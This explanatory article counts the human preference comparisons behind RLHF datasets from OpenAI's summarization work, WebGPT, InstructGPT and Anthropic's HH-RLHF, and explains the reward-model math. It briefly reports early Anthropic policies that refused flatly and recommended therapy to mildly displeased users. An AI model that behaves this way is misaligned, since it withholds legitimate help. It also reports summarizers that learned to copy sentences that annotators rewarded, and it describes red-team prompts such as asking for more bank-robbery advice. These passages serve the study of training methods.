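# How many human preference comparisons were used to train language models, from OpenAI's summarization work to Llama 2

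## What is a preference comparison, and what do developers do with it?

A preference comparison is one person's judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that develop chat models pay annotators (called labelers or crowdworkers in some papers) to make large numbers of these judgments, which they use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer, then uses its predictions to train the chat model.

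In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used preference comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a good backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of their time was enough to train the backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to text summaries, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used it on general assistants.

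A chat model usually goes through two stages before RLHF. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example responses and the developer trains the model to imitate them. SFT is common but not essential. Anthropic skipped it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

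### One comparison, from prompt to training example

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a short post from the forum Reddit as an example, which will serve as the prompt here. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The model must summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

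Developers then collect two responses to the prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several versions of their model and also used summaries that Reddit users had written. For their chat model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023, *LLAMA 2*) sampled the two responses from two model variants and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are.

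In one summary of the beach post, the writer has a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. The other summary includes that this is his first ever date, that he is cycling there and that he is nervous, but leaves out how he knows the girl. Neither summary is plainly wrong, and the annotator might prefer the second.

Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. In OpenAI's summarization project, they also marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Meta's annotators wrote the prompt, had to pick one response, and then graded their preference from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The basic training example needs only the prompt and the two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative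 on the screen, so both responses may be wrong.

### How the reward model learns from it

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score for that response. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs one number. Nobody tells the model what the number should be, since the annotator never gave one. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is

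P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Training then means adjusting the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

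loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with the natural logarithm.

Say the reward model gives the first-date summary a score of 1.5 and the other summary 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first-date summary is σ(1), about 73%. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator had preferred the other summary, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or about 1.31.

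| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Loss if the annotator agrees | Loss if the annotator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model had given to the rejected response, which is 0.27 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with high probability adds very little, so the value of another hundred thousand comparisons depends partly on how many of them are like this.

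The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5, and a score means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly describes the reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons", to be tested on comparisons it has not seen.

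The formula also assumes that a single number can represent what people want. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists reasons to doubt this: preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, and have several dimensions. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability that a person prefers one option at 95%, however far apart the two scores are.

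On average, though, the curve can fit quite well. Bai and colleagues checked how often annotators preferred the higher-scored response at each size of score gap. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments, the results were close to the Bradley-Terry prediction. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators preferred the higher-scored response slightly more often than predicted.

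### How the scores train the chat model

The chat model being trained is called the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in early RLHF work was proximal policy optimization (PPO). No person takes part in this loop, so a limited number of comparisons can be used to train the policy on many more responses. Stiennon and colleagues ran the loop for a million responses.

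A policy that chases the score alone will drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the response under the policy / its probability under the SFT model).

They set β to 0.05. The logarithm averaged 18 in their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, so the penalty averaged 0.9, nearly as much as the gap between the two beach summaries in the example.

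Rejection sampling is a simpler route. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the policy on it as if a person had written it. Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling for the earlier versions of Llama 2's chat model and added PPO later.

### Why judging is easier than writing

One reason to spend money on comparisons rather than on more written examples for SFT is that people can recognize good work they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a main motive for their method. SFT also trains the model to imitate every example in the set, including those an annotator wrote on a bad day or on a task they do poorly. Touvron and colleagues argued that the best annotators' writing limits how good an SFT model can get, while a person can still choose sensibly between two answers that are both better than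 their own.

Some evidence supports this. Meta's researchers examined 180 examples and found that their SFT model's responses were often competitive with the annotators' own, so they concluded that they could shift effort from writing responses to comparing them. In OpenAI's summarization project, people preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size.

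Comparisons also avoid a problem with scores, which is that people use rating scales differently. Two people may agree about which response is better but give it quite different scores out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some of their tasks, and just as useful for training.

### What an agreement rate measures

Choosing between two responses can still be hard, as the two beach summaries suggest. The agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons in which two people choose the same response, would be 50% if both chose at random. In OpenAI's summarization data, it was 72% among annotators and 73% among researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 72.6% among the annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Bai and colleagues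 found a rate of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

These agreement rates are a poor way to rank the projects, because the tasks differed and agreement depends heavily on how similar the two responses are. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% of the time on the easiest. Agreement also doesn't show that a choice is right, since two people who share a misconception can agree on the wrong one.

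An agreement rate is also different from the reward model's predicted preference. If each annotator independently has a 73% chance of preferring the first-date summary, two of them agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. For them to agree 73% of the time, each would need about an 84% chance of preferring that summary.

Because annotators disagree, a developer can pay for several judgments per comparison or for single judgments on more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they still usually paid for one judgment per comparison so they could cover more of them. A project that collected three judgments per comparison would report fewer comparisons for the same amount of annotation work.

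### Why old comparisons lose value

As the policy improves, its responses stop resembling those in the earlier comparisons. The reward model then has to score text unlike its training data, and Touvron and colleagues warned that its accuracy can fall quickly. They addressed this with on-policy data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term for pairs generated by the model in training or a recent checkpoint (a saved version) of it. Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data than in the rest of reinforcement learning, and that responses from the current family of models generally qualify.

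Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones with the latest model before each round of tuning. Ouyang and colleagues described the same cycle for InstructGPT, but most of their comparisons came from models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and only some from models also trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. More recent evidence favors fresh data. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, training one model on pairs from another gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline, and often nothing.

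So a developer has to keep collecting comparisons rather than rely on one large set. A published total may be the sum of many batches, some comparing responses from models the developer had long since replaced.

### What the published figures count

Papers on RLHF report the size of their data in several units. The simplest is the pair, which is one comparison and consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The number of prompts equals the number of pairs only if annotators saw exactly two responses to each prompt and judged them once.

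For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, and reported the size of the dataset in prompts. A ranked list of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of four contains six pairs and a list of nine contains 36. Those 36 pairs provide less information than 36 separate comparisons because they reuse the same nine responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training data at the expense of new cases. They got better results by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

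Conversation data can also be counted in dialogue turns. Anthropic's annotators chose between two responses at each of the model's turns, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. Bai and colleagues report that a typical conversation contains about four comparisons. These comparisons overlap too, since each later one includes the earlier turns.

The number of rows in a dataset is the least reliable measure of how many comparisons it contains. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset* uses a format for Anthropic's data in which each row has a "chosen" and a "rejected" column, so one row is one comparison. But Touvron and colleagues gave each response its own row when they trained their reward models, so 512 pairs made 1,024 rows.

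Developers also differ in which comparisons they discard. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the annotator marked the weakest available preference. Meta's researchers kept a category for near-ties in the data they used to test their reward models. Readers can't convert one of these units into another without knowing how each project collected and filtered its data.

The two best-known totals are the 64,832 comparisons OpenAI released with its summarization paper in 2020 and the 1,418,091 Meta reported for Llama 2 in July 2023. It is unclear whether the two totals count the same thing, how much of the difference is real growth, what Meta gained from collecting so many, and why leading developers have rarely published a total since.

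## How many comparisons did OpenAI collect, from summarization to InstructGPT?

In 2019 OpenAI's researchers used about 60,000 human judgments to train each of their main summarization models. They released 64,832 comparisons with their next summarization paper in 2020, then collected fewer, 21,548, in 2021 for a model that answers questions by searching the web. For InstructGPT in 2022 they reported 33,207 prompts but not the number of comparisons. Annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, so the set could contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

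### 2019: picking the best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two tasks the model continued a passage from a book, and annotators picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In two more tasks it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Annotators from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four responses at a time and picked the best. An annotator reads each post only once, so showing four responses together spreads that reading time over more of them.

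The reward model learned from these choices through a formula that extends Bradley-Terry from two responses to four. If the responses have scores r_1 to r_4, then

P(annotator picks response i) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

An annotator who picks the best of four responses prefers it to the other three, so 60,000 choices imply 180,000 pairwise comparisons. The annotator's ranking of the other three is unknown.

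The style tasks needed little data. Annotators preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative made the choices instead of a human annotator. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training directly on the program's scores.

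OpenAI trained summarization models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 choices. Each figure is for a single model, and the paper gives no total for the project. For Reddit posts and for news articles, the results cover one run with 15,000 choices, one with 30,000 and three with 60,000. If no two runs shared any data, that would add up to 450,000 choices across both kinds of text. Several runs may have reused judgments of the original model's summaries, so the true total could be much lower. Still, OpenAI may well have collected more judgments for this paper than for the better-known one that followed.

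The 60,000 also includes repeats. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five annotators each to measure agreement. That is an average of 1.2 judgments per question (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5), so 60,000 judgments cover about 50,000 different questions. But the figure leaves out the test questions Scale used to find and remove poor annotators. In a short training run, those could easily outnumber the judgments the reward model learned from.

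### What the annotators were rewarding

The summarization models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text.

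Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long and didn't tell annotators to penalize copying. The researchers concluded that the annotators had been judging a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

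The agreement rates support this. Two people choosing at random among four responses would agree 25% of the time, while two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The main text reports 38% agreement between a researcher and an annotator on the happiness task and 46% on Reddit summaries. An appendix gives 44% and 38% instead, and lists the main text's figures as agreement between pairs of annotators. By either account, the annotators agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

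The way OpenAI collected the data made this harder to catch. Most of the summarization runs used online collection, in which annotators judged the policy's latest responses while it was still training. The number of judgments the system required by a given point in training was

N_0 + (N − N_0) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²),

where N_0 is the number collected before training began, N is the final number, and n is how many of the T = 2 million training responses the policy had written. The formula front-loads the work: halfway through training, annotators had to have supplied three quarters of the judgments that were outstanding at the start. Training paused if they fell behind. The system retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

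Annotators preferred summaries from the model trained with online collection about 65% of the time over those from a model trained on the same number of judgments of the original model's output. But a bug in any part of the system could break the whole run, and by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's judgments might already have gone into the reward model. It was also unclear whether more data helped. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the researchers thought much of this was noise. They believed data quality was the main limit on their results and planned to collect data in batches next time.

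### 2020: 64,832 comparisons, collected in batches

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, carried out that plan. They sent annotators a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, and then sampled new summaries for the next batch. They also reduced the number of responses per judgment from four to two, so each judgment was now a pairwise comparison.

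The bigger change was in how the researchers worked with annotators. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and built their own website for the task. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and on some of these they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some had video calls with the researchers to go over disagreements. The researchers measured agreement throughout the project by drawing between 10% and 20% of each person's comparisons from a common pool, and they fired the lowest performers.

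The task was also slower. Before seeing the post, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. Someone who has just read the post can easily miss ambiguity in a summary because they already know what happened. The instructions described six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post.

All this seems to have worked. On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that annotators were better judges than researchers. The subset also contained only pairs of summaries from a single 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model. Across the reward model's whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

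The training set took thousands of hours of annotators' time. Two thousand hours would average just under two minutes per comparison, so the actual average was probably longer. The researchers usually paid for only one judgment per comparison and discarded little of the data. Leaving out judgments that annotators had marked as less confident made the reward model worse, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy.

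### How the 2020 dataset grew

OpenAI trained four generations of reward model during the project, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point. An appendix lists the sources of the summaries in each training set and the number of comparisons of each type. Adding these numbers gives the size of the dataset at each of the four stages.

| Reward model | Comparisons in the training set | Added since the previous one |
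|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 |

The last total is 123 (0.2%) short of the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI announced, and Stiennon and colleagues don't explain the gap. OpenAI also released the data from its evaluations, so the public files contain more than 64,832 judgments.

The appendix also shows how the content of the comparisons changed. The first reward model was trained on almost equal numbers of two types of comparison, one between an SFT model's summary and a Reddit user's, and the other between two summaries from the same SFT model. The first two training sets included no summaries from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Of the 17,564 comparisons added for the fourth, 12,081 (69%) included at least one such summary. These comparisons made up only 23% of the finished dataset because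 it also kept the earlier ones.

Human-written summaries appear in 44% of the final 64,832 comparisons, partly because most batches included some comparisons between these and the SFT model's summaries to check whether annotators' standards were shifting over time. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that they weren't. The reward model trained on these comparisons like any others.

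The researchers wrote that they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. They thought a simpler approach could probably reproduce their results. The total therefore seems to reflect a series of practical decisions rather than an estimate of how many comparisons summarization requires.

### 2021: fewer comparisons for a harder task

For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected a third as many comparisons as the summarization project. They trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser to answer open-ended questions, nearly all of them from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model could search, follow links, scroll, and save quotations from the pages it found. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph, using the quotations as references.

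Annotators compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and rated the answers on several qualities before giving an overall preference. They judged claims by whether a reliable reference backed them up or they were common knowledge, and didn't have to check independently that they were true. Most of the intermediate steps were optional 90% of the time, but a comparison took about ten minutes on average.

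At that rate, the 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. The summarization project also took thousands of hours. WebGPT had about a third as many comparisons, but that doesn't mean OpenAI put in a third of the work, because the count doesn't reflect how much reading and checking each comparison took.

Nakano and colleagues left most of what annotators recorded out of the reward model's training. They used only the overall preference, and they merged "much better" with "better". They kept ties and trained the reward model to predict that each answer had a 50% chance of being preferred. They also tried using the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve the reward model's accuracy.

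There are three reasonable counts of WebGPT's comparisons. Annotators made 21,548, of which about 16,000 were used to train the final reward models and the other 5,500 or so were used for evaluation. OpenAI then released the 19,578 comparisons it had marked as suitable for reward modeling by the end of the project. Other projects' counts can be ambiguous in the same way, since papers often give only one number and don't always specify which it is.

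The dataset reflects the views of a fairly small group. OpenAI hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a labeling company, and the five most active contractors produced about half of the project's data. Annotators and researchers agreed 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other had a preference.

### 2022: InstructGPT reported prompts

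Both of those projects had one kind of task, but Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that could follow almost any written instruction. Summarization made up only 4% of the customer prompts in their reward model data. The largest category, at 46%, was open-ended writing, such as stories, emails and advertisements.

Customers supplied most of the prompts, but a team of about 40 contractors ranked the responses. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, in which candidates had to recognize sensitive content, rank responses much as the researchers did, and write good answers to delicate questions. The prompts for the reward model were divided as follows.

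| Who wrote the prompt | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 26,584 | 14,399 |
| Annotators | 6,623 | 3,488 |
| Total | 33,207 | 17,887 |

The researchers kept the validation prompts out of training so that they could test the reward model on them. Customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. OpenAI took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out those containing personal information.

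Annotators wrote the remaining fifth of the training prompts because people rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions, so OpenAI had few to collect until it had a first instruction-following model. For supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote most of the training prompts (11,295 of 12,725).

For each prompt in the reward model data, an annotator saw between four and nine responses. They scored each response from 1 to 7, answered questions such as whether it followed the instruction, and then ranked the whole set. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. It used rankings to collect comparisons faster, since an annotator could produce as many as 36 pairs after reading a prompt once.

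### Why 36 pairs are worth less than 36 comparisons

Many of the pairs in a ranking follow from the others. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C, so the third pair adds no information. Sorting nine responses takes at most 19 well-chosen pairwise comparisons, so at least 17 of the 36 pairs are redundant. Sorting four responses takes at most five comparisons, so at least one of the six pairs is redundant.

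The pairs also share an annotator and a prompt, so an annotator who misunderstands the prompt or favors long answers can affect the entire ranking. Such errors would tend to be less correlated across 36 separate comparisons made by different people on different prompts.

The overlap also explains why the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it up to eight separate times in one pass, with much the same effect as several passes.

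Their solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. (A training batch is a group of examples that a model processes before its next update, and is unrelated to the batches in which developers collect comparisons.) For a prompt with K ranked responses, the loss is the average over its pairs:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × the sum of log σ(r_better − r_worse) over all the pairs.

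Training now updates the model once using all the pairs from a prompt, instead of returning to the same responses repeatedly. Because the loss is an average, a prompt with 36 pairs carries no more weight than a prompt with six. The method also takes less compute, since the reward model scores each response only once. A ranking of nine responses needs nine passes through the model, compared with the researchers' figure of 36 for handling the pairs separately.

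### How many pairs InstructGPT could have had

Ouyang and colleagues never reported the number of pairs, nor how often annotators ranked four responses, five, or some other number. It is still possible to work out the range. If annotators ranked the responses to each of the 33,207 training prompts once, and always ranked the same number, the totals would be:

| Responses per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Pairs in the training set |
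|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 |
| 6 | 15 | 498,105 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 |
| 8 | 28 | 929,796 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 |

The real set presumably mixed prompts with different numbers of responses, which would put the total between the first row and the last. The researchers also dropped tied pairs before training, which would lower the total, but they don't report how many. If most prompts had only four responses and ties were common, the total could fall below 199,000.

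The best clue is a remark in an appendix that the number of pairs was "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of prompts. Taken literally, this means about ten pairs per prompt, or some 330,000 in all, which annotators would produce by ranking five responses to each prompt. But people use the phrase loosely, and it would also fit an average of 15 or 20 pairs per prompt. The remark makes the top of the range less likely but doesn't rule out half a million pairs or more.

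These figures cover only the training set. Annotators also ranked responses to the validation prompts, and including those raises the totals to 51,094 prompts and between about 307,000 and 1.84 million pairs. This range is more comparable to WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons, which include some that OpenAI used only for evaluation.

Even with 199,000 pairs, the InstructGPT training set would be three times the size of the 2020 summarization dataset, and with 1.2 million it would be close to the 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta reported for Llama 2. But annotators produced the InstructGPT pairs in about 33,000 ranking tasks, roughly half the number of separate judgments in the summarization dataset.

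## How did Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset reach about 170,000 comparisons?

In April 2022, Anthropic published a paper on a dataset of about 162,000 comparisons. Annotators chose the more helpful of two responses in roughly 118,000 of them and the more harmful in the other 44,000. The public version, HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), has 169,352, apparently because it also includes the comparisons Anthropic set aside for testing.

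Bai and colleagues give no overall total, but they list five rounded numbers that add up to 162,000 in a passage about which models the annotators talked to. This sum may also be the closest thing to a published figure for the first version of Claude, Anthropic's chat model. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI companies disclose about this kind of training, Chalkidis (2025) used Bai and colleagues' paper and Anthropic's follow-up on AI feedback as the main documentation for that model because there was no other. However, the Bai paper came out about a year before Claude's release, and Anthropic could have collected much more data in that time.

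### Several comparisons per conversation

Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts as they chatted with the model, whereas OpenAI's mostly judged responses to prompts that someone else had written. At about four comparisons per conversation, Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons come from around 40,000 conversations. Making several comparisons in one conversation saves reading time, since the annotator already knows what came before. But like the pairs in an InstructGPT ranking, these comparisons are less varied than the same number made separately.

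Some of the comparisons were first collected to evaluate models. To find out which of two models was better, the researchers had annotators chat with both at once and choose between their responses at each turn. They then added these choices to the training data.

Late in the project, annotators hired through Upwork could also edit one of the model's two responses. When they did, Anthropic assumed the edited response was better than the original and stored that comparison instead of the annotator's choice between the two responses. The researchers estimated that this affected less than 10% of the data from the last stage of collection, or fewer than 2,200 comparisons.

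### Two collections with opposite instructions

For the helpfulness data, annotators asked for help with any text-only task, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest response. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but otherwise largely let them decide what helpfulness meant. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

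For the harmlessness data, annotators did red teaming, in which they deliberately tried to get a model to misbehave, such as by using toxic language or helping with a bank robbery. They then picked the more harmful response. The researchers suggested, for example, thanking the model for its earlier advice on robbing banks and asking for more. Anthropic warned annotators that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

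For the harmlessness data, annotators picked the more harmful response. In an early version of the task, they had to provoke harmful behavior while picking the less harmful response, and some found this confusing and made errors. Picking the more harmful response also let them push the model further, because the conversation continued from the response they chose. In training, the reward model learned to score the other response higher.

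However, these conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the data did little to teach the model how to respond well to harmful requests, such as by explaining the harm or trying to talk the person out of it. A flat refusal was enough to score well. Some early policies were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advised other developers to have annotators choose the better response.

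The 162,000 comparisons therefore include judgments of two different qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, presumably because a helpful response to a harmful request is good by one standard and bad by the other. Reward models trained on both collections could learn both qualities. Because there were fewer harmlessness comparisons, weighting each one two or three times as heavily raised the average accuracy across the two collections.

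### Three tranches from better and better models

Anthropic collected the data in three tranches, nearly all of it with 52-billion-parameter models. The tranches differ in how the model produced the responses that annotators compared.

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Initial model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
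| Rejection sampling | Best of several responses, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic produced the initial model through context distillation, which trains a model to respond as it would if its prompt always began with example conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

For the second tranche, Anthropic used rejection sampling only to choose which of this model's responses to show annotators. A reward model trained on the first tranche scored the responses, and each one shown was typically the highest-scoring of 16. This slowed the conversations, and when annotators who earned a fixed amount per task pointed this out, Anthropic raised their pay.

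Collecting the third tranche took about five weeks, at roughly 4,400 comparisons a week. Whenever the researchers updated the reward models and policies, they retrained them from scratch on all the data so far. They usually had several versions in use at once because RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied. They collected no harmlessness data at this stage, so nearly all the harmlessness data shows how the initial model responded to provocation.

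Most of the paper's experiments use only the first two tranches, because the researchers ran them while still collecting the third. The correct total for the models in those experiments is therefore 140,000 comparisons rather than 162,000.

As the models improved, annotators' choices got harder to predict. The final reward model matched their helpfulness choices 74% of the time on test data from the first tranche, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Bai and colleagues wanted these harder comparisons because a reward model must be able to tell good responses from very good ones to keep improving the policy.

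Anthropic's researchers tested this by training two policies on the same amount of helpfulness data, one on about 44,000 comparisons from the first tranche and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three tranches. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which shows that two datasets of equal size can have quite different value. Size also mattered, since the reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

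### A few prolific annotators and little screening

Anthropic began with US workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them had produced around 80% of the data, so the researchers reviewed only those workers, checking how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They expected people who write well to judge well too. Those who passed joined a group of about 30 "select" annotators, roughly half of them from Upwork. A larger group from MTurk mainly did red teaming.

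Within the select group, MTurk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons each week. They took on more work than the people from Upwork, and because they were paid per task, they had a reason to finish conversations quickly. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

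The researchers didn't screen annotators by their agreement rates. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite approach in its 2020 summarization project.

Bai and colleagues measured agreement between researchers and annotators on about 320 comparisons and found a rate of 63%, which they called poor. They suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With so few comparisons, chance alone could shift the agreement rate by about five points in either direction.

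Anthropic also tried having annotators review each other's conversations, but those who chose difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so screening by agreement could have removed some of the annotators who produced the most useful conversations.

### Millions of comparisons from public websites

Before training its reward models on any of this data, Anthropic trained them on comparisons it had built from public websites. It had introduced this stage, called preference model pretraining, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The comparisons came from answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Anthropic could pair better texts with worse ones from each source without paying annotators to compare them, and a typical dataset contained millions of pairs.

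They then turned each pair into two comparisons. If text A was better than text B, the model was trained to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and to score B higher with "bad" than with "good". This doubled the number of pairs without adding new judgments, and training on the new pairs usually worked better than training on the originals. The researchers suspected that a model trained on the original rankings learned preferences it later had to unlearn.

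This stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn more from small sets of human comparisons. The benefit was clear with 500 pairs and smaller with 5,000, so the stage may have helped less with a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. The 162,000 comparisons don't include the ones from websites. Adding those would bring Anthropic's total into the millions, but most of the total would have little to do with how an assistant should behave.

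Anthropic also used a language model to reduce the number of prompts it needed from people. For reinforcement learning, it combined 137,000 prompts from the first two tranches with 369,000 that the model generated. The policy learned about equally well from either kind.

### What Anthropic released

When the paper came out, Anthropic had released only the helpfulness data and promised to release the harmlessness data later. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method that uses HH-RLHF, lists the size of each part of the full release.

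| Part of HH-RLHF | Training | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | 43,835 | 2,354 | 46,189 |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | 52,421 | 2,749 | 55,170 |
| Helpful, online | 22,007 | 1,137 | 23,144 |
| Harmless, base | 42,537 | 2,312 | 44,849 |
| Total | 160,800 | 8,552 | 169,352 |

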